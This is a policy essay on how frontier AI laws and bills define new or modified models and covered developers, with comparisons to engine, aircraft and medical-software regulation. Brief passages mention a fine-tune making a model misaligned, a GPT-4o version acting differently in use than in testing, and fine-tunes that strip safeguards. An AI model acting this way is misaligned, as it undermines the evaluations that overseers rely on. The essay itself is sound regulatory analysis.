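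New York's definition of "person" could change the result for Extended because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's list of definitions does not include "person". If Firm A and Firm D had planned Extended together, New York could perhaps treat them as one developer and count all 1.3×10^26 FLOP. An ordinary licence to use Base would probably not be enough, because Firm D would then be acting on its own.

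The duties also differ slightly. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each required topic, including how it decides that a model is substantially modified. A framework that doesn't address substantial modification will therefore be harder to defend in New York. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports but face no penalty under that provision if they don't.

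New York may also find it easier to clarify the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power as broad, so the department could probably issue guidance on substantial modifications. California's legislators removed a proposed power for the state's attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the main definitions, including those of frontier model and frontier developer, every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The first review could address the gap around Extended, but the legislature would then have to change the law. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill use a matching definition, so any correction in California would have to be repeated elsewhere to keep the laws aligned.

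## The proposal to regulate developers instead of models

A law could avoid the question of whether Reason is a new model by placing duties on Firm A itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for this approach, which they call entity-based regulation, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would use a characteristic of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, to decide whether the law covers it, and then regulate its risky activities as a whole. SB 53 partly takes this approach by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold.

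The proposal would cover only developers of the most advanced AI, which Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate to be five to ten American companies. They describe their view as exploratory and expect some rules about particular models and uses to remain.

### Why a "new model" is hard to define

Many rules require a report for each new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a developer would know when it has made a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software, often without training anything from scratch. If every change to the weights counted as a new model, companies would have to file reports on trivial updates. A narrower definition would have to specify which changes matter, but researchers still disagree about which technical features cause serious risk.

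The European Commission published a usable definition later the same month, which counts each large pre-training run as one model. But Firm A still has to work out when a version needs a new assessment, and California has each large developer write its own test for substantial changes. So it is possible to define a new model, but neither approach gives a definition that reliably tracks changes in risk.

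Measuring a model's compute raises similar problems. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning from its users, all the compute used to run it might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a better model design. Its developer uses the design to train a new model with much less compute, and that model discovers another improvement. Legislators would have to decide whether each successor inherits the original model's legal status. They could answer these questions, but different states could choose different answers, and developers could adjust their training to stay just below a limit.

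The paper's main example of a model that compute thresholds miss is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models of the time in mathematics and programming. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research that suggests o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. By the 6PD formula, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

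A law could instead cover companies whose models have dangerous abilities, but companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Such abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of the value of regulation at this stage is in finding out what the risks are, so they don't want the law's coverage to depend on already knowing them.

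### Risks that belong to no single model

Some risks have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method, and a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models. An employee could sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. A company could also quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. A risk assessment of Reason might not cover any of these risks.

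Other risks come from several models working together. Dozens or hundreds of small models can divide up a task and run in parallel, and together they may be able to do things that none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models: a highly capable agent with no unpublished knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Both models could pass separate tests that miss what they could do together.

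These examples are good reasons to give companies duties that go beyond their individual models, but weaker reasons to use spending as the trigger, because a law can use a compute threshold to select companies and then regulate everything they do. The paper accepts that such a law would bring many of the same benefits. SB 53's safety frameworks already cover some company-wide matters, such as internal governance.

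### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial institutions according to features such as their size, partly because financial products change quickly and vary from firm to firm. A failure in a bank's internal processes can also turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts from the individual product. Drugs take years to develop, and a pill that has already shipped won't normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later.

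The comparison with banks fits models that run on the developer's own servers well, because their safety depends on monitoring, filters and security that the company has to maintain every day. When Anthropic's classifiers had an eleven-month gap, for instance, the company's protection against misuse was weaker even if its models' weights had not changed.

Supervising the developer of an open-weight model helps most before it decides to publish the model. After that, closer supervision of the developer can't make the published copies safer. Unlike a pill, which stays the same after it is sold, those copies can also become more dangerous later, because other people can train them further.

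### A $1 billion trigger

The paper's sample wording for a law defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on broad data, with the aim of giving them general abilities comparable to or better than a typical person's. A company that spent $1 billion on software for reading X-rays would probably not be covered.

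The amount is only an illustration, and legislators could choose a different one or count only spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need updating less often than a model-based one, because the set of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Legislators who aren't specialists can also follow changes in company spending more easily than changes in training methods.

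They also describe hybrids, such as a law that covers every developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, or with $100 million of compute, and then regulates the company as a whole. The law could also make high annual spending a condition of coverage. A company would still face some of the problems of measuring compute, but for only one of its models. Firm A would be covered because of Reason, so it would not need to calculate Mini's total or decide how to count the training of Mini's teacher.

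It is less clear whether Firm A would meet the $1 billion threshold. At $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the compute for its five models, including Mini's training data, cost about $117 million. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip time used to develop Olmo 3, and the same share would raise Firm A's compute bill to about $650 million. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. At 90%, Firm A would have spent about $1.17 billion and would be covered if all the spending fell in one year. A spending test therefore includes work that most compute thresholds leave out, but the law needs clear accounting rules to define which work counts.

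### Regular reports instead of a report for each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace reports on each new model with two duties. A developer would regularly disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous new tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm. This second duty would apply whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new training method.

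They suggest a similar solution for model specs, documents that describe how a developer intends its models to behave. A company would have to make sure that an up-to-date spec covered each of its public models, but it could write one spec for all of them or several.

Suppose Firm A spends $1.2 billion a year and reports every six months. One report would cover Base, Chat, Chat 1.1, Reason and Mini. Nobody would have to decide whether Mini is part of the same model as Base, a decision that changes Firm A's duties under EU law. Firm A would probably have to give separate notice of Reason as a major decision. Chat 1.1 could wait for the next report unless Firm A had found a serious change in its behaviour.

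The clinic supplier would have no duties, because it spent only about $1,000 on training. The law would also not cover Firm D if Extended, at about $40 million, was its only project, even though Firm D added 44% to Base's compute. If Firm D spent more than $1 billion on similar research in the same year, it would have to include Extended in its reports, even though Firm A did most of the training.

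Clinic might still appear in Firm A's report if the supplier fine-tuned it through Firm A's API, because Firm A would then be storing and running the model. If the supplier had downloaded the weights instead, Clinic would not appear in anyone's report.

The paper claims that under this system "nothing of legal significance" depends on where one model ends and another begins. That seems right, but much would still depend on the words "major" and "substantial", which two companies could interpret as differently as they interpret California's "substantially modified". The advantage of combining the two duties is that a mistake only delays disclosure. If Firm A wrongly decided that Reason was a minor change, it would still have to disclose Reason's new abilities in its next regular report. Under a rule that requires a report only for each new or substantially modified model, Firm A might never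 publish a report on Reason.

Regular reports won't reveal a problem that the company has not looked for. If a narrow fine-tune made Chat 1.1 misaligned, Firm A could truthfully report that it had found nothing. The requirement to describe its tests would help, because a regulator could see whether Firm A had checked Chat 1.1's behaviour at all.

### Splitting a company to stay below the limit

One objection is that a developer could divide its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with this problem before. Courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for what their companies do, banking regulators look for common control, and labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer. An attempt to split up a developer would also be easy to notice, because so few companies work at the frontier.

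This answer is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for independent companies that cooperate. If Firm A and another developer each spent $600 million on a joint model, neither would reach the limit. The paper mentions "related entities acting in concert" in its conclusion, but its sample wording has no rule for them. Legislators could add a rule like the one proposed by Casper and colleagues, which would treat formal partners as a single developer.

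A company could also stay below an annual limit by spreading its work over time. If it spent $900 million a year for three years, it would never be covered, despite spending $2.7 billion in total. Counting spending over several years would largely prevent this.

### Dangerous models from small developers

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may not stay limited to the biggest spenders. Training R1 from DeepSeek-V3 took 147,000 chip-hours, or about $300,000 at $2 an hour. V3's weights are public, so another company with the right expertise could have attempted a similar upgrade for about 0.03% of the proposed limit.

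Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They still think it would be necessary, because the companies with the most advanced systems would continue to create distinctive risks that society would need to understand. If only a manageable number of smaller companies could build a particular kind of dangerous system, a separate set of rules could cover those companies.

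If the abilities spread further than that, the paper offers no complete solution. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

Compute thresholds have much the same weakness. R1 and Mini are both far below 10^25 FLOP. The EU at least partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. A law based on spending could similarly let a regulator designate companies. That would reintroduce a judgement about individual models, but only in the few cases where the regulator had evidence of danger.

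### Spending, compute and revenue as signs of risk

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguished four kinds of threshold, based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of making a model, including compute; properties of the model, such as its test results; and the model's impact, such as its number of users. The report's criticism of generic developer-level thresholds applies only in part to a threshold based on frontier research spending. Such a threshold is less generic than one based on the number of employees, and is in effect a cost threshold applied to a whole company.

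In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a response to an early version of the California report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed that compute, combined with other measures, was better for the time being than developer-level thresholds. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI but gave their own views. They argued that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary considerably. They thought a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and linked to the risk in question, and that compute met these conditions best.

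Their comments came three months before the Carnegie paper, but they answer its argument about o1-mini well. Longer reasoning improves a model's answers, but with the same amount of reasoning, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. So o1-mini shows that a compute threshold can miss capable models, but not that training compute no longer matters.

Spending is probably a weaker sign than compute of what any one model can do. A company can spend a lot on research that fails, or pay high salaries for work that a competitor does more cheaply. Compute is also far from perfect, since Mertens and colleagues found that models vary widely in the performance they get from it. Spending is more useful for finding companies that hold valuable methods, run many experiments and use powerful models internally. The better trigger therefore depends on whether the duty concerns a product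 or the company's work as a whole.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest treating derivatives differently depending on a rule's purpose. If documents for similar models would only duplicate each other, a regulator could require them for just one of the models. Rules meant to prevent a particular risk or use might have to cover derivatives and distilled models too, because companies could otherwise easily avoid the rules. Under this approach, Chat 1.1 might need no documents of its own but would still have to comply with any rule against helping with biological weapons.

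Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold to one based on compute or training cost. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with a financial interest in exempting the AI start-ups it invests in, but some of their practical objections are sound. For example, if one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million, it is hard to say what the result cost. It is even harder when a developer combines several models or distils one.

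They use a distilled Llama model from DeepSeek as an example. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research would bring the total closer to $1 billion. The lower figure may be too low, because about 4–5×10^21 FLOP would cost $4,000 to $5,000 at 2024 prices. Even so, the two totals differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

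This is a strong argument against cost thresholds for individual models, but it does not apply in the same way to a company's total spending. Firm D knows what it paid for its own research and would not have to work out its share of Base. They also object, and this applies to both measures, that start-ups raise large sums because they have to spend heavily to compete, so high spending does not make a company "Big Tech". They argue that revenue shows when a company has succeeded in the market and can afford lawyers and auditors.

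However, a revenue threshold would trigger some of the most important duties too late. A company can train a dangerous model, use it internally and have it stolen before selling anything. A start-up that spends more than $1 billion a year on research can also afford some security and testing, whatever its revenue.

Appenzeller and Perault consider the $5 million revenue threshold in a Colorado proposal much too low. They mention the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal and the $550 billion cut-off in a competition bill in Congress as possible templates. The Texas threshold is 200 times the one in SB 53, and when they wrote, it would have exempted specialist AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among the most advanced in the world.

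### Critics in 2026

Thomas (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about start-ups. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* proposes an AI counterpart to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Any organisation that maintains a model of at least 10^26 FLOP would have to join. Thomas argues that the membership criteria should include start-ups that develop new models, because members would help to write the rules. He expects the cost of membership to be tiny next to the cost of frontier-scale compute.

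If a high spending limit means that only the largest companies join the body that writes the rules, they can write them to suit themselves. They also have an interest in where the limit is set. Thomas would therefore have the government supervisor set the limit and eventually replace it with a capability test. The supervisor could also designate companies that had plainly organised themselves to avoid the rules.

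Thomas proposes a separate rule for foreign open-weight models. A company could deploy one in the United States only if the model was on an approved list, and the company would have to declare that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. This would be a light duty for the clinic supplier if Chat were a foreign model. Unlike a spending trigger, the rule would cover deliberate changes by companies of any size, but it would not cover accidental ones.

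Maldonado wants to keep a trigger that applies to models but tie it to capability. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to define a frontier model and update the definition regularly. A capability trigger would handle small, capable models like o1-mini better than a compute or spending threshold would. But it would raise Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about companies that prefer not to look for dangerous abilities, unless someone other than the developer did the testing.

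### The FRONTIER Act

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law. All three combine duties for companies with rules about particular models, in different proportions.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained one is a frontier developer and must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Heavier duties depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, counted together with its affiliates:

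| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | a safety framework for all its frontier models and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

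The lower spending limit averages $333 million a year, a third of the amount in the Carnegie paper. Because the bill counts spending over three years, it would cover the company that spent $900 million a year. The revenue threshold is low enough that few companies spending $1 billion would fall below it.

Read literally, the July definition of an affiliate includes only companies connected through an intermediary, so a subsidiary that Firm A owned directly might not count. This is presumably a drafting error, but it could help a company that wanted to divide its spending.

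Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models by tying coverage to research investment. That describes the two upper tiers well, but the basic tier has no spending test, so a small company that trained a frontier model would have to publish reports.

It might even have to do so after a small fine-tune. The July bill drops SB 53's separate test of the developer's own compute, which makes it easier to argue that inherited compute counts. If it does count, Firm D would be a frontier developer because of Extended. The clinic supplier would not be one, because Clinic is below 10^26 FLOP. But if it had spent the same $1,000 fine-tuning Reason, it could have had to publish a report or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

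The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change to a model's deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. If Firm A published Reason's weights, it would need a new report even though the model had not changed. This addition is sensible because outsiders can remove safeguards once the weights are public.

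The definition covers new features much more clearly than further training, which can give a model new abilities. If Firm A gave Reason another round of reinforcement learning, the result might count as a new model, a substantial modification or neither. The official who administered the law would have 180 days from its enactment to write more detailed criteria, which should cover further training explicitly.

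The bill's emergency power applies to individual models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The administering official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but could not lower them. This protects small companies from a gradual expansion of the law, but it would prevent the government from extending the ordinary duties if dangerous abilities came to require much less compute and money.

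The table compares the developer triggers, assuming that Firm A spends $1.2 billion a year on frontier research and has revenue of $1 billion, and that Extended is Firm D's only project.

| Trigger | Firm A | Clinic supplier | Firm D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion of research a year | covered, with all five models | not covered | not covered |
| Their hybrid: has trained one model with 10^26 FLOP | covered because of Reason, with all five models | not covered | covered if Firm A's training of Base counts |
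| Revenue above $100 billion | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Thomas: maintains a model of at least 10^26 FLOP | covered because of Reason | not covered | covered because of Extended |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | large frontier developer; must report on Reason | not covered | probably a frontier developer, but not a large one |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

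### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act makes the release of a model the main trigger. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system that requires a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition of a new model matters more in a licensing law than in a reporting law, because the developer has to wait for approval. If Chat 1.1 needed its own licence, Firm A might postpone useful corrections, but if one licence covered everything built on Base, Firm A could release Reason without approval. A licensing law therefore needs a clear test for modifications, preferably with a quick procedure for minor ones.

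The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, has an earlier trigger. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before the companies deployed them to customers or internally, so a developer could not avoid testing by keeping a powerful model for its own research. Evaluators already inside the company could also check a minor version more easily than an outside body that had to start a new review.

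Under another duty in the draft, which applies to the company rather than to any model, CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. A developer could not get around such a limit by splitting a large improvement into several small updates, because the total growth would be the same. CAISI would need a measure of capability that stayed reliable from one version to the next, which is difficult when new models quickly reach top scores on existing tests.

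### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

Anthropic proposed both kinds of trigger in 2026. Thomas reports that Anthropic's June white paper used several company-level financial tests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks criticised the draft for classifying models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

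Kumar and Manning forecast about three times as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 at the end of 2026, which gives this criticism some support. If inherited compute counted, the lower threshold would cover even Clinic. A financial test like the one in the white paper would exempt the clinic supplier and most start-ups without raising the compute threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, though the complaints that prompted this came from safety advocates, who thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

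The White House accord of September 2026 uses no threshold. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made voluntary commitments, and a White House task force has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The duty applies to a company because it signed, regardless of how many models it has or how it modifies them. This is the simplest developer-based trigger, but it leaves out any company that has not signed, however powerful its models are.

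## How regulators of engines, aircraft and medical software handle variants

Whatever triggers an AI law, someone has to decide whether a changed model needs new tests. American regulators already make similar decisions about other products. Engine makers test one engine to represent a group, aircraft makers need approval for design changes, and makers of medical software can get advance approval for a range of updates. These methods depend on knowing roughly how a change will affect the product, which is harder with AI models.

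### Engine families

A manufacturer may sell many versions of a truck engine, and testing the emissions of every one would be expensive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore certifies engines in groups called engine families. The eCFR's *Selecting engine families*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires manufacturers to group heavy-duty road engines that they expect to have similar emissions of the main pollutants throughout their useful lives. Engines in one family must normally have the same:

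- combustion cycle and fuel;
- type of cooling (air or water);
- method of drawing in air, including the position of the valves or ports;
- catalytic converters and other exhaust treatment;
- cylinder arrangement and spacing;
- type of control (mechanical or electronic);
- numerical emission limits.

Neither power nor brand is on the list. A manufacturer can split a family if it shows that some members will have different emissions. In unusual circumstances, it can also combine engines that differ in the listed features if it shows that their emissions will be similar. A family lasts for only one model year.

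The manufacturer then tests the emissions of one or two engines from each family. Under the eCFR's *Testing requirements for certification*, it normally chooses the version that injects the most fuel per cylinder in each combustion cycle at maximum torque, but it must choose another version if that one seems more likely to exceed a limit. The EPA can repeat the tests, and its results become the official ones. The next year, the manufacturer can ask to reuse its data, but broadly only if nothing relevant to emissions has changed, the same engine is still the right one to test and the data meet the current requirements.

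The consequences of a failed emissions test depend on which engine fails. For marine engines, the eCFR's *Demonstrating compliance with exhaust emission standards* treats the whole family as non-compliant if any engine representing it exceeds a limit. If a production-line engine fails, the eCFR's *What happens if one of my production-line engines/equipment exceeds the emission standards?* suspends the certificate for only that engine until the manufacturer has fixed and retested it.

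The EPA can also order a selective enforcement audit (SEA), in which the manufacturer tests a sample of engines from the production line. The eCFR's *How do I know when my engine family fails an SEA?* bases the result on an acceptable quality level of 40%, so a family can pass even if a few engines fail. If the family fails, the EPA may suspend its certificate at every factory, even if the failed engines came from only one, according to FindLaw's *What happens if a family fails an SEA?*. The EPA can also revoke the certificate if the manufacturer's remedy is inadequate or requires a design change. The manufacturer must then modify the family and show that it complies before selling it again, according to J. J. Keller's *When may EPA revoke my certificate under this subpart* (2025).

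### Finding a worst-case model

The EPA wrote these rules for engines, so applying them to AI is an inference. To apply them, an AI developer would need a list of features that predict risk and a way to pick the riskiest model in each family.

Dangerous capabilities come closest to meeting these conditions, because Firm A could treat a copy of Reason that does not refuse requests as the worst case for Base, Chat and Chat 1.1. But the most capable model overall may not be the best at every task. R1, for example, was slightly worse than V3 at following formatting instructions.

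Behaviour has no equivalent of the fuel rate. A list of design features like the EPA's would put the harmful and benign fine-tunes from Domingues and colleagues' experiments in one family, and nothing on the list would indicate which to test, so Firm A would still have to test the behaviour of every version. The EPA's rules offer a modest precedent for treating capabilities and behaviour separately, because a manufacturer can measure pollution on one engine and fuel consumption on another.

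The European Commission's one-model rule resembles an engine family without the safeguards. An engine family includes only engines that are expected to be similar, and it expires every year. The Commission groups models by descent alone and sets no expiry date. If the EU followed the EPA's approach, Firm A could keep Reason in the same family as Chat only by showing that their risks were similar. A year would probably be too long for AI, but the family could expire every six months.

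The 40% quality level is a poor fit for the most serious AI risks. Air pollution comes from many engines together, so regulators can tolerate some that exceed the limit. But a single dangerous model could cause a disaster, and every copy of its weights has the same flaw.

The EPA's power to look for "defeat devices" is more useful. A defeat device makes an engine's emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the official test. The EPA can test an engine under any conditions the engine could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. AI models can show a similar gap between testing and use without anyone intending it, as the repaired GPT-4o did when prompts resembled its old training data. A regulator should therefore be able to run tests the developer did not choose.

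### How aviation regulators classify a change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. When someone changes a certified design, the work required depends on how much of the original approval still holds. The table combines the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* and *Changes requiring a new type certificate* with small-plane examples from the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016).

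| Type of change | Test | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness | simplified approval, possibly before the FAA sees any data | none given |
| Major but not significant | an appreciable effect, but the basic design and the original assumptions still hold | applicant shows that the change complies, and can generally use older standards | a small change to a winglet |
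| Significant | the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions used for certification no longer hold | affected areas must meet current standards, with some exceptions | adding cabin pressurisation |
| Substantial | so extensive that the design needs an almost complete new investigation | new type certificate | changing the number of engines |

A new name does not affect the result. The FAA notes that manufacturers choose model names for business reasons, so very different aircraft can share a name and nearly identical ones can have different names. Grouping AI models by brand would have the same problem.

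An outside firm that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, the firm must show that its change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify this in a signed statement. The firm is then responsible for the modification, while the manufacturer remains responsible for the original design.

The FAA classifies a change the same way no matter who makes it. Under a similar AI rule, adding 4×10^25 FLOP of training to Base would have the same status whether Firm A or Firm D did it, which is not the case under the EU's guidelines.

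Modifications can also conflict. If an aircraft combines several supplemental changes that were not designed to work together, making them compatible may count as another major change. A similar rule would suit merged AI models, because the original models may have passed safety tests only separately.

Williams and colleagues, who make the comparison with AI themselves, suggest that minor model updates might need little or no oversight while major ones trigger a full re-evaluation, and that evaluators should consider how a modification affects the whole model. The FAA's question about assumptions would work well for AI. If Firm A judged Chat safe partly because Chat could not plan a cyberattack, and Reason can plan one, Reason needs a new assessment however little training it took.

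The method is harder to apply to AI where it depends on identifying which parts of a product a change affects. An engineer who alters a wing can usually work out which parts of the aircraft need new evidence, and the rest can keep their old approval. But fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones, as emergent misalignment shows, so a supplier that retested only Clinic's medical answers could easily miss a problem elsewhere.

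Approving every outside modification would also be a huge task, because thousands of firms fine-tune models. Clinic would probably count as a major change, since its supplier deliberately altered how Chat behaves, but for small changes, good records may be more practical than approval. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from EU food law, which requires a business to know who supplied a product and who bought it. If modifiers kept similar records, a regulator could trace a faulty derivative back to its base model and find other models with the same problem.

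### The Boeing 737 MAX

A long series of small changes can turn an old aircraft into a very different one. The FAA described this problem in 1997 and noted that manufacturers were applying for fewer new certificates. It tightened the process with its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), which covers changes by manufacturers and outside firms. Applicants must now tell the FAA about any planned sequence of changes, and the FAA can reassess related changes as a group.

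These rules did not prevent the failures of the 737 MAX. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 by amending the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected its handling. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered MCAS, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

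The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. An international review for the FAA found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted. In 2020, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

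A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing could have made the same assumption about pilots in a new application. But amending an old certificate makes it easier to examine each change separately and miss how the changes interact.

An AI developer takes a similar risk when it updates only part of a safety assessment. Suppose Firm A rated Chat low-risk because a person would approve each of its actions, then let customers run it unattended. The weights would be the same, but the assumption about human supervision would no longer be true.

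Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in December 2020. According to the IAWG, a working group of aviation authorities, the law required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended certificates and make sure that evaluations of a change account for the whole aircraft. In 2024 the FAA proposed that applicants for new or amended certificates for large airliners disclose certain safety-critical information, and continue to do so afterwards. The proposal did not cover supplemental certificates.

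The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends comparing a changed aircraft with a fixed "reference type design". The manufacturer would need a new certificate once the accumulated differences required it to produce nearly all its evidence of compliance again. The committee does not generally favour reference designs, and presents its definition as a compromise in case the FAA adopts them.

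For AI, a fixed reference would help with small updates that add up. Asking how much old evidence is still valid would give a reasonable result for Reason. Firm A would need new tests of Reason's capabilities and behaviour, but could keep its records of Base's pre-training data and perhaps much of its security assessment. By the committee's standard, Reason is probably a significant change to Base rather than a new design.

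### Advance approval for medical software

Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device in the United States. Its maker normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. This is awkward for companies that may want to retrain their AI software whenever they have better data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later.

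Under that guidance, a company submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without applying again. The company should not release an update that fails the agreed tests. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application, and the plan cannot cover a new intended use for the device.

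For example, a company that makes a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the types of scanner, the source of the images and the minimum accuracy on a separate set of test scans. The company could not add a tumour detector under this plan.

The FDA also guards against drift. Many companies get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

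Extending this method to general-purpose models is again an inference, although Williams and colleagues suggest a related process based on drug regulation, with notification for minor changes and prior approval for major ones. The developer would have to describe its changes beforehand but not predict their exact effects, because it would test each update before release. This is an important advantage because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict.

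The harder condition to meet is that the agreed tests must catch any unacceptable effect. This is realistic for a stroke detector, which has one task and a measurable error rate. A general-purpose model can fail in far more ways, including some that nobody thought to test for when writing the plan.

Clinic is probably the best candidate in the example family for a plan that sets out future updates in advance. Its supplier could plan regular updates based on new medical guidelines, with limits on how much they may change how often Clinic recommends urgent care. Firm A could write a plan for routine updates like Chat 1.1, provided the tests covered general behaviour as well as capabilities. Reason would be a poor fit, because Firm A trained it to gain new abilities and could not set sensible limits on them in advance.

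Advance approval is most useful where a law already requires approval. It could provide the quick procedure for minor changes that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would need. The EU has no such licensing system, but companies already provide six-month development outlines under the Code of Practice. The AI Office could ask them to include limits and tests for each planned update in those outlines.
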